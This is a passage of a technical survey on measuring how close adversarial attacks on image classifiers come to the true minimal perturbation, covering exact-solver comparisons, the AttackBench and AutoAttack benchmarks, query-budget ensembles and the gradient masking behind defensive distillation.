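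Gradients from other networks can replace some of the missing information. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their attack, PARS-OPT, that adds gradients from two substitute networks to the random directions. On Inception-v4, its mean untargeted distance after 2,000 queries was 9.91, compared with 15.12 for CGBA-H, the best attack that used only the predicted class. The gap was smaller after 10,000 queries, when the attack's mean distance was 3.05 and QEBA's was 3.66.

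## How close attacks come when the exact distance is known

Comparing attacks shows which one finds the shortest perturbations. Measuring how much longer those are than the minimal ones requires an exact solver, and exact solvers finish only on small networks. Carlini and colleagues measured this gap for one attack on ten images in 2017, and Marro and Lombardi measured it for a pool of seven attacks on about 4,500 images in 2023.

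### The Carlini–Wagner attack against Reluplex

Carlini and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify each of ten MNIST images as each of the nine other digits, 90 targeted problems in all. For each problem, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find an initial adversarial input, then used the exact solver Reluplex to search for the one closest to the original image. They did this under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms for two versions of a network with about 20,000 weights, one trained normally and one trained adversarially.

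| Norm | Training | Problems finished | Attack's distance | Exact distance | Mean reduction | Attack's distance, all 90 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% | 0.063 |
| ℓ∞ | adversarial | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% | 0.219 |
| ℓ1 | ordinary | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% | 7.55 |
| ℓ1 | adversarial | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% | 8.19 |

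The distances in every column but the last are averages over the problems that Reluplex finished. The mean reduction is the average percentage by which the exact distance was shorter than the attack's. A reduction of 11.6% means that the attack's distance was about 13% longer than the exact distance.

Reluplex finished so few ℓ1 problems partly because expressing absolute changes requires an extra ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels. Six problems are too few to support a conclusion, and Carlini and colleagues exclude them from their own conclusions. On the adversarially trained network, the average ℓ1 distance fell by only 1.2%, but the average percentage reduction per problem was 6.3%, so the larger relative errors occurred at the shorter distances.

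The problems Reluplex finished were also the easier ones. On the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 on the 38 finished problems but about 0.078 on the other 52. Reluplex had shortened those 52 distances by about 2% on average when it ran out of time, and nobody knows how much shorter they could get.

Some individual errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% below, so the attack's distance was at worst almost twice the exact one. When Carlini and colleagues examined the most extreme cases, they found that gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial input and then settled in a worse local minimum.

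Gradient descent found the nearest adversarial input when it started a small step from the image towards that input. Starting with a random step didn't help much, as one would expect with 784 pixels. The two-unit network needs a larger first step. From (1, 0), the step has to cover two thirds of the distance to the nearest boundary point before the second unit switches on and the gradient changes.

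When the error was large for one target class, it was often large for the same image's other targets too. The 81 finished problems come from only ten images, so they provide less evidence than 81 independent measurements would.

Carlini and colleagues take the average error as support for the hypothesis that gradient-based attacks are about as good as any other. The average supports it for this network, but the error on a single image can make its margin look almost twice as large as it is.

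The exact distances also allow a test of adversarial training that doesn't depend on any attack. On the 35 ℓ∞ problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's distances give nearly the same factor, 4.3, because its relative errors on the two networks were similar. But in seven of the 35 problems, adversarial training shortened the exact distance, by 12.8% on average. The attack's distances alone could not have established this, because their error is about as large.

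### Seven attacks against MIPVerify

Marro and Lombardi wanted to know whether a defence could use attacks instead of exact solvers to estimate each incoming input's margin and flag the input if the margin looks too small. They used 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three small architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with pruning and a penalty that makes ReLU units more stable. The resulting nine networks per dataset had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

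They ran seven attacks on every image under ℓ∞ and kept the closest adversarial input that any of them found. The exact solver MIPVerify then searched for the nearest possible one, with its main run limited to two hours per image. The project took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on a single processor core. They published the solver's and attacks' adversarial inputs as a dataset, UG100, so that others can compare new attacks with exact answers.

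The closest adversarial example found by the pool of attacks was on average 4.09% farther from the original image than the exact minimum on MNIST, and 2.21% farther on CIFAR-10. The error was less than 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary image file, for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. This threshold is less strict than it sounds for CIFAR-10, because the exact distances on one of those networks were only a few times 1/255.

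The distances found by the pool of attacks were on average 0.26% too high on one CIFAR-10 network and 8.76% too high on an adversarially trained MNIST network.

Marro and Lombardi also ran the attacks with faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer. The errors with these settings were 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than with the slower settings on one dataset and slightly higher on the other.

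### Which attacks mattered

The table gives each attack's average overestimate with the slower settings, and the pool's overestimate without that attack. With all seven attacks, the pool's overestimate was 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, alone | MNIST, pool without it | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 11.0% | 4.26% | 19.4% | 2.50% |
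| Iterative gradient sign method | 10.9% | 4.35% | 20.0% (92% success) | 2.21% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 4.65% | 10.7% | 3.83% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 4.33% | 6.1% | 4.02% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 6.76% | 509% | 2.54% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 4.09% | 31.8% | 2.21% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 4.09% | 1,207% | 2.21% |

On MNIST, the Brendel–Bethge attack was less accurate on its own than PGD, but removing it from the pool of attacks reduced the pool's accuracy more than removing any other attack. Because it starts from a misclassified input, it tends to fail on different images than the other attacks do, so it can correct the pool's worst errors even if its average accuracy is poor.

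The same attack's average error of 509% on CIFAR-10 is probably due to its settings. This slower version used a learning rate 100 times smaller than the faster version's and may have stopped before it got close to the exact distance. The faster version's error was 51%.

DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on CIFAR-10, although more elaborate attacks usually beat it on large networks. Most of the networks tested here have a single hidden layer, so DeepFool's affine approximation may work unusually well. On each dataset, three attacks together came close to the full pool. PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge reached 4.71% on MNIST, and PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool reached 2.54% on CIFAR-10.

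### Correcting a predictable overestimate

For many purposes, an attack that always overestimates the margin by 10% is as useful as an exact solver, because dividing its result by 1.1 gives the right answer. Marro and Lombardi point out that a defence needs only the distance to the boundary, not the nearest adversarial input itself, so a consistent error does no harm. They therefore fitted a straight line for each network,

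true distance ≈ β₁ × (attack's distance) + β₀,

and measured how well it fits with R², the share of the variation between images that the line explains. The average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

An R² of 0.99 means that the typical error left after the correction is √0.01, or 10%, of the standard deviation of the true distances. If the distances average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the remaining error is about 0.002, which is 5% of the average distance, not 1%. The correction would then remove the bias, but the error on a single image would be about as large as the average overestimate was before.

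The corrected distance is also not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the margin, as the attack's own distance is. It may be too long or too short. To control how often it is too long, Marro and Lombardi used quantile regression, which fits a line that a chosen share of the true distances fall below. If that share is 1%, the line is an approximate lower bound that fails for about one image in a hundred.

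They checked these lines on images left out of the fit. The 1% line failed on average for 0.9% to 1.3% of those images in 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack setting, and for 4.1% in the other. In the worst case, the line meant to be above 99% of the true distances was above only about 90% of them. This matters little because the attack's uncorrected distance is already an upper bound for every image.

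A line fitted to one network may be wrong for another. Dividing the attack pool's distances by 1.0876 would correct the average error on the MNIST network where the pool did worst, but on the CIFAR-10 network where it did best, the same division would turn a 0.26% overestimate into an underestimate of about 8%. Fitting a new line requires exact distances for at least a sample of images on the new network, and these are intractable to compute when the network is large.

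Even on a single network, correcting an attack's distance works only if inputs with similar attack distances also have similar margins. On the two-unit network, gradient descent gives a distance of 2 from both (1, 0) and (1, −5), but the true margins are 0.744 and 2. No formula that uses only the attack's distance can be right for both.

### Unsolved images and small networks

The UG100 averages leave out the images for which MIPVerify did not prove that it had found the minimum, which were 11.95% of the MNIST images and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 images. The share varied greatly between networks. MIPVerify proved the minimum for every image on three CIFAR-10 networks, but for only 56% of the images on another.

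The excluded images may well be harder for attacks too. When the margin is large, the solver has to search a larger region where more units can switch, and those switches also give gradient descent more chances to miss the closest adversarial example. If the pool's distances were 20% too long on the excluded CIFAR-10 images, for example, the average error over all images would be about 5% instead of 2.21%.

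The choice of networks has a similar effect. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that balanced accuracy against MIPVerify's ability to finish. Five of the six architectures have only one hidden layer, and accuracies range from 84% to 96% on MNIST and from 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10. Networks that are easy for an exact solver tend to have few units that switch near an image, which makes them close to affine there and probably easier for attacks as well.

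Marro and Lombardi also tested only ℓ∞, and say that their results may not hold for other data distributions or other defended models. In the GeoCert experiments, which measured ℓ2 distance, the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated the average margin by almost half on small digit classifiers. That figure is for one attack rather than a pool of attacks, but it gives little reason to expect errors of 2–4% in every norm.

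### Larger networks

*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) compares AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, with a complete verifier on three deeper MNIST networks. The networks have two, four and six hidden layers, with 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLU units respectively. AutoAttack gave an ℓ∞ distance for 40 images on each network. The verifier then looked for closer adversarial inputs that the network put in the same wrong class, lowering the distance by 2% at a time until it proved that none was left or 30 minutes had passed.

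The verifier shortened the distance in 53.3% of the 120 cases, by 26.3% on average and 58% at most. AutoAttack's distance was therefore 36% longer than the verifier's at the average reduction and 2.4 times as long at the largest. Even if AutoAttack was exact in all the other cases, the average reduction over the 120 would be 14%, several times the error of the pool on UG100.

The true errors may be larger, because the verifier can time out before it reaches the minimum and it considered only one wrong class. In a separate test with a one-hour limit, the verifier solved 70 of 90 robustness queries on the smallest network, but only 31 and 35 of 90 on the two deeper ones. It isn't clear how much of the difference from UG100 comes from depth, because AutoAttack searches within a fixed ε and its four attacks differ from the seven in the pool.

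For networks with tens of thousands of units, the available exact answers are for a fixed ε. The results of Tjeng and colleagues let us calculate how many vulnerable images PGD missed. Here, an image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but MIPVerify found an adversarial input within ε. Each row is a separate network that received certified training for its ε.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Vulnerable images, share of test set | Share of these that PGD missed |
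|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 2.49% | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.2 | 6.45% | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.3 | 14.39% | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 0.4 | 22.85% | 43% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.1 | 1.54% | 7% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.3 | 12.96% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 4.36% | 18% |

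On MNIST, the share of images that PGD missed rose with ε and did not depend consistently on the network's size. These shares do not measure error in distance, since an attack that overestimates a margin of 0.39 by only 4% misses the image at ε = 0.4.

Tjeng and colleagues also compared images with the same margin on networks trained for different values of ε, and found that PGD failed more often on the networks trained for larger values. An attack's error therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the margin, which is another reason not to apply a correction estimated on one network to another.

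*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one such failure. PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found no adversarial input within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from a handwritten eight. A mixed-integer solver found one that the network classifies as a two. That input was in a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, and the gradients elsewhere in the ball did not lead there.

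*E-Globe* (2026) makes a related comparison on CIFAR-10, using the worst output score within a fixed ε instead of the distance. PGD's score was often more than 0.2 from the optimum, while a slower search stayed within 0.005. However, PGD took only 0.002 seconds per case, so this is weak evidence of how close a thorough attack would come.

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), existing benchmarks usually have no known answers for difficult cases. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by training networks to misclassify chosen points near particular inputs, then keeping only the points that several strong attacks failed to find. Of its 26 networks, 22 had at least seven such points, mostly very close to the decision boundary. Ordinary training may rarely produce similar networks, but these show that a strong attack can fail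 even when an adversarial input is known to exist within ε.

When no solver finishes and the problem wasn't built to have a known answer, an attack can only be checked against certified lower bounds, which are usually too loose to show how close it came. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), PGD's distances on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training were 1.5 to 5 times the best certified bounds. Even at a ratio of 1.5, the attack's distance could be anywhere from exact to 50% too high.

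## Comparing attacks on large networks, where the exact distance is unknown

No exact solver finishes on large image classifiers, so researchers run many attacks on the same images and use the smallest perturbation found for each image in place of its true margin. They then score every attack against these values. The seven attacks on UG100 produced values of the same kind, but researchers could check these with an exact solver.

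### A score relative to the best known distances

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, introduced a score of this kind, which later work calls the attack optimality index. It compares areas under robustness curves. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on unchanged images and ε₀ the perturbation size at which the record's curve reaches zero. If R is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and R* is the area under the record's curve, the index is

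(ρε₀ − R) / (ρε₀ − R*).

An attack that matches the record on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

In an example with three images that the network classifies correctly, attack A finds distances of 1, 2 and 3, and attack B finds 2, 1.5 and 3. The record, which is the smallest distance found for each image, is 1, 1.5 and 3, so ε₀ = 3. When every image starts out correctly classified, the area under a curve is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The areas are therefore 2 for A, 2.167 for B and 1.833 for the record. A scores (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.833) = 0.857, and B scores 0.714.

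If the true margins are all 0.5, A's distances are on average four times too long, but the scores stay the same. The index therefore measures only an attack's strength relative to the others in the pool. If a third attack found a distance of 0.5 for the first image, A's score would fall to 0.75 and B's to 0.625, although neither attack had changed.

The scale also depends on the most robust image in the set. If there were a fourth image on which both attacks found a distance of 10, ε₀ would rise to 10 and the scores to 0.980 and 0.959, even though the errors on the first three images would be unchanged. If the largest distance in the record is five times the average, for example, a score of 99% corresponds to distances about 4% above the record, not 1%.

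### How AttackBench runs the attacks

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. Cinà and colleagues ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the whole test set, and on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images.

AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 queries per image. Forward and backward passes count separately, so this usually allows 1,000 steps. AttackBench enforces the limit without changing the attack's code by wrapping the network in software that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the closest misclassified input the attack has found, because many implementations return only their last point, which may be further away than an earlier one.

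AttackBench also includes fixed-budget attacks, running each at ten values of ε. It starts from 1 under ℓ2 and from 1/255 under ℓ∞, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until both have occurred, then bisects. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 100 steps.

### Which attacks came closest to the record

The table shows the leading attack for each norm, with its average score over the networks. APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a form of projected gradient descent that sets its step size automatically. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that, like ALMA, adjusts the weight of the classification penalty as it runs.

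| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, over 98% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up, lists the same four attacks as the most consistent. Nearly all the high-ranking attacks normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of them uses a fixed step size. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, yet even with its queries split among ten values of ε, it did better under ℓ∞ than attacks designed to find the minimum distance.

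An average over networks can hide large differences. These are the ℓ2 scores, in per cent, on the five CIFAR-10 networks for APGD and attacks from earlier sections. The network with masked gradients uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Attack | Standard training | Certified defence | Adversarial training against unseen attacks | Adversarial training with augmented data | Masked gradients | Average |
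|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 83.2 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 81.2 | 90.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 98.4 | 37.6 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 1.2 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 40.6 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 26.5 | 40.9 | 78.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 30.9 |

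Without the masked-gradient network, FAB would average 94.0%, close to DDN's 95.3%. ALMA had the highest score of any attack on the network trained with augmented data but did poorly on two other networks. The ranking therefore depends on which networks the benchmark includes, and someone testing an ordinary adversarially trained network might reasonably choose an attack with a low average.

The Brendel–Bethge attack's last place probably has little to do with its method. On the standard network, it made 634 forward passes per image but no backward passes, and it succeeded on 5.4% of the images, about the share that the network misclassifies without an attack. It evidently failed to find a misclassified input to start from. Its score of 26.5% on this network is still puzzlingly high, because the formula should give a score close to zero to an attack that fails on almost every image. The wrapper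 may have saved misclassified points that the attack did not return.

### Different implementations of the same attack

Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points at each ε, which is five in ART and one in the original. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the queries before the search could reach smaller values of ε.

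On ImageNet, the original code scored much lower than the version in another library, AdvLib, with 36.2% against 95.9% under ℓ2 and 39.1% against 97.0% under ℓ∞. The two versions minimise different losses by default, which may explain the gap, although the original code did well on CIFAR-10.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's average ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 ranged from 64.8% to 81.8%, depending on which of five libraries' implementations was used. Some versions of this attack and of FAB need an extra query at each step because they compute the gradients of two logits separately, when one backward pass could give the gradient of their difference. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Such large differences in score between libraries make it more plausible that implementation differences caused some of the contradictions between published comparisons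 of DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### AutoAttack

Since no single attack always matches the record, evaluators often combine several. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to need no tuning. It tests whether an image has an adversarial input within a fixed ε and counts the image as vulnerable if any of four attacks succeeds:

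- APGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD aimed at each of nine wrong classes, with a different loss;
- FAB aimed at each of nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

APGD begins with steps of length 2ε. At set points during the run it checks whether the loss has been improving, and if not, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Like FAB, the second version of APGD is insensitive to the scale of the logits, thanks to its loss. In its untargeted form, the loss for a correctly classified image is

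−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits. With logits of 10, 8 and 2, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25, and it is still −0.25 if every logit is a million times larger. On one CIFAR-10 defence, this made all the difference. APGD left robust accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy and at 0.00% with the targeted form of the new loss.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 defended networks with AutoAttack. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher. Many of the original evaluations had used attacks that were too weak.

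AutoAttack doesn't always find the lowest known accuracy. *RobustBench*, the public ranking that uses it, lists the lowest known accuracy for each defence next to AutoAttack's result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper chose attacks automatically instead of manually, but still for a single ε.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries among attacks

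Scionis and colleagues use the optimality index to choose combinations of minimum-norm attacks automatically. Their procedure starts with no attacks. At each step it evaluates giving any attack more queries, in multiples of 100 up to 1,000 per run, and selects the option that raises the average index most per added query. It stops when it reaches the total query limit or when no option raises the average index.

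Suppose attack A from the worked example needs 100 queries and attack B needs 200. The procedure picks A first, which gives a score of 0.857. Suppose another 100 queries for A would shorten its second distance from 2 to 1.8, raising the score by 0.057. Adding B instead would raise it by 0.143, which is a larger gain per query, so the procedure adds B to the ensemble even though B is the weaker attack on its own.

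The pool contained seven attacks, with extra runs that start from random points or aim at a particular wrong class. The one new attack, APGDmin, turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack by adjusting the radius during a single run, much as FMN does. Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table shows how the procedure divided the queries. PDGD is a close relative of PDPGD.

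| Norm | With 4,000 queries per image | With 12,000 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 3,200, PDPGD 600, FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 2,900, PDPGD 800, FMN 300 | APGDmin 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | APGDmin 1,600, PDGD 1,400, ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGDmin 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 3,200, FMN 800 | APGDmin 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

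DDN, which leads AttackBench under ℓ2, gets no queries in the ensemble, while ALMA, whose average is much lower, gets a full run. The two benchmarks use different networks, and an ensemble gains most from an attack that succeeds where its other attacks do badly.

### What extra queries buy

Scionis and colleagues needed a complete robustness curve for AutoAttack to compare it with the ensembles, so they ran it at ten values of ε for each network and joined the results with straight lines. These are the average index scores, in per cent, over the 13 held-out defences.

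| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| ℓ1 | 97.83 | 97.83 | 98.61 | 98.94 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14 | 98.83 | 99.36 | 99.56 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23 | 99.29 | 99.47 | 99.57 |

Under ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences with 4,000 queries. Under ℓ1, it did so on eight with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, it did so on ten. Many of the ℓ∞ differences are only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, so the straight lines in AutoAttack's curve could have affected some of these results.

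Tripling the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score by 1.12 points under ℓ1, 0.73 under ℓ2 and 0.28 under ℓ∞. Most of each gain came from the first 4,000 extra queries. Running the entire ℓ2 pool, with every random start and target class, would take roughly 95,000 queries per image. The smallest ℓ2 ensemble uses about 4% as many and gets within about 1.2 points of the record. Building the record still requires running the whole pool on the networks used to choose the ensemble.

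AutoAttack can do better when only robust accuracy at the ε that papers usually report matters. At that ε, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat it on only five defences under ℓ∞, but on ten under ℓ1 and all 13 under ℓ2. AutoAttack can also need far fewer queries on weak defences, because it succeeds early on many images. On the held-out networks, it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image at that ε.

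The largest improvement was on an ImageNet defence under ℓ2. AutoAttack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 20.3%, and the ensemble lowered it further to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. Nearly a quarter of the images on which all four of AutoAttack's attacks had failed therefore had an adversarial input within ε.

The extra queries matter less for ranking defences. Scionis and colleagues ranked all 30 networks by the area under their robustness curves. For six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

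They also suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop, because more queries can only lower it further. This shows that the new defence does worse in the benchmark, but it doesn't prove that it is less robust, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it much more.

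The number of queries is only a rough guide to running time. In AttackBench, APGD scored 98.0% under ℓ1 on ImageNet and PDPGD scored 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long.

### When similar attacks agree

Attacks that fail for the same reason can find nearly the same distances and all be wrong. On the two-unit network, DeepFool, DDN, FMN and the Carlini–Wagner attack, each started from the input itself, find distances of about 2, 1 and 0.2 for the inputs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2.8, 0). These distances become the record, so every attack scores close to 100%. The true margins are 0.744, 0.620 and 0.2, so the average recorded distance is about twice the true average.

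Something similar happened with the k-winners-take-all defence, which AttackBench includes as its network with masked gradients. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, the best of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 32.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. AttackBench's pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so its record for this defence is probably too high. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own pool and note that it could include other kinds of attack, since the index uses only distances.

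Agreement among attacks can also mislead when the network wasn't designed to hide its gradients. The ℓ1 attack that did better when Shirian and colleagues restricted it was APGD, which ranks first for ℓ1 on ImageNet in AttackBench. Even a top-ranked attack can therefore miss perturbations that it is allowed to use.

A certified lower bound on robust accuracy limits how far an attack's estimate can be from the true value. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with certified training at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. The two versions of APGD left robust accuracy at 95.32% and 94.88%. Square Attack lowered it to 93.97%, and the full AutoAttack to 93.96%. A proof guarantees at least 93.32% for this network, so no attack could lower the figure by more than another 0.64 points.

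## What follows when an estimated distance is taken for the true one

Researchers estimate margins mainly to find out whether a defence has made a network more robust, or to understand networks, for example how the decision boundary moves during training or why some networks generalise better than others. In both cases, they usually treat the distance an attack finds as the margin. This can be harmless even if the distance is much too long, provided the error is about the same for everything they compare.

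### Defensive distillation

A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, propose a defence that uses a high temperature during training. They train a network at, say, T = 100 and record its probabilities for every training image. These probabilities then serve as the labels for a second network with the same architecture, which they also train at T = 100. Finally they set T back to 1 and use the second network.

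They expected this to make the network less sensitive to its input. For fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities, and they argued that the trained weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. But training changes the logits. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network must make its logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of a digit classifier's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Once the temperature is 1 again, logits of this size give probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1, which a small change to the image barely alters.

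Multiplying the two-unit network's score by 100 has the same effect. The boundary doesn't move, so the margin at (1, 0) is still 0.744. If f is the difference between two logits, the probability of the wrong class at (1, 0) is 0.27, and the gradient of that probability has length 0.098. With 100f, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the gradient's length is about 2 × 10⁻⁴², which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent accurately. An attack that follows this gradient may not move at all, which makes this another case of gradient masking.

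Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, which completely changes at most 112 pixels. At temperature T = 100, distillation lowered the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The effect grew with the temperature. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20. Masking would produce the same pattern, because the logits grow with T, so these results do not establish that distillation works.

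Papernot and colleagues define a network's robustness as its average margin and estimate that margin with the attack. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55% of the pixels (about 12) to 14.08% (about 110). The second number is close to the attack's limit of 112 pixels, so it may mostly reflect where the attack stopped.

### What the repaired attack found

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two smaller changes to how the attack chooses pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of the distilled network's images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

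Carlini and Wagner's explanation of why the original attack failed is less convincing. The published attack uses the gradients of the logits to find pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the others, even though most of the other classes may have no chance of winning. They argue that larger logits make this flaw worse. But multiplying every logit by the same number wouldn't change which pixels the attack picks, so the size of the logits alone can't explain the failure. Vanishing probabilities are a more likely cause, since the inventors of the defence told Carlini and Wagner that they had used probabilities when attacking distilled networks.

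Whatever the cause, the true distance had not grown as much as the estimated one. The estimate rose from 12 pixels to 110, but the repaired attack needed only about 36. These pixel counts can't rule out a small gain, because they are all upper bounds and come from separately trained networks.

Trying more attacks doesn't make the estimated distance more reliable if they all fail for the same reason. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. That method follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which also vanishes when the network's output probabilities are close to 0 and 1, so its failure probably added little evidence that the defence worked.

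A month later, Carlini and Wagner published stronger attacks that minimise a penalty on the logits. On distilled networks, these attacks succeeded on every image tested, in ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They built adversarial images on an undefended network, pushing them far enough past the boundary that this network misclassified them with high confidence, and the distilled network misclassified them too. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a modified version of the defence, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original.

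### Signs of a failed attack

Many other defences had the same problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues wrote that stronger attacks had broken most defences soon after publication, and that researchers still regarded adversarial training as the most reliable.

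Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed because of masked gradients:

- it doesn't succeed on every image even with no limit on the perturbation, although images of other classes obviously exist;
- its success rate doesn't rise when ε does;
- one large gradient step works better than many small ones;
- an attack without gradients works better than one with them;
- random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the attack found none.

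Square Attack's result on the k-winners-take-all defence is an example of the fourth sign.

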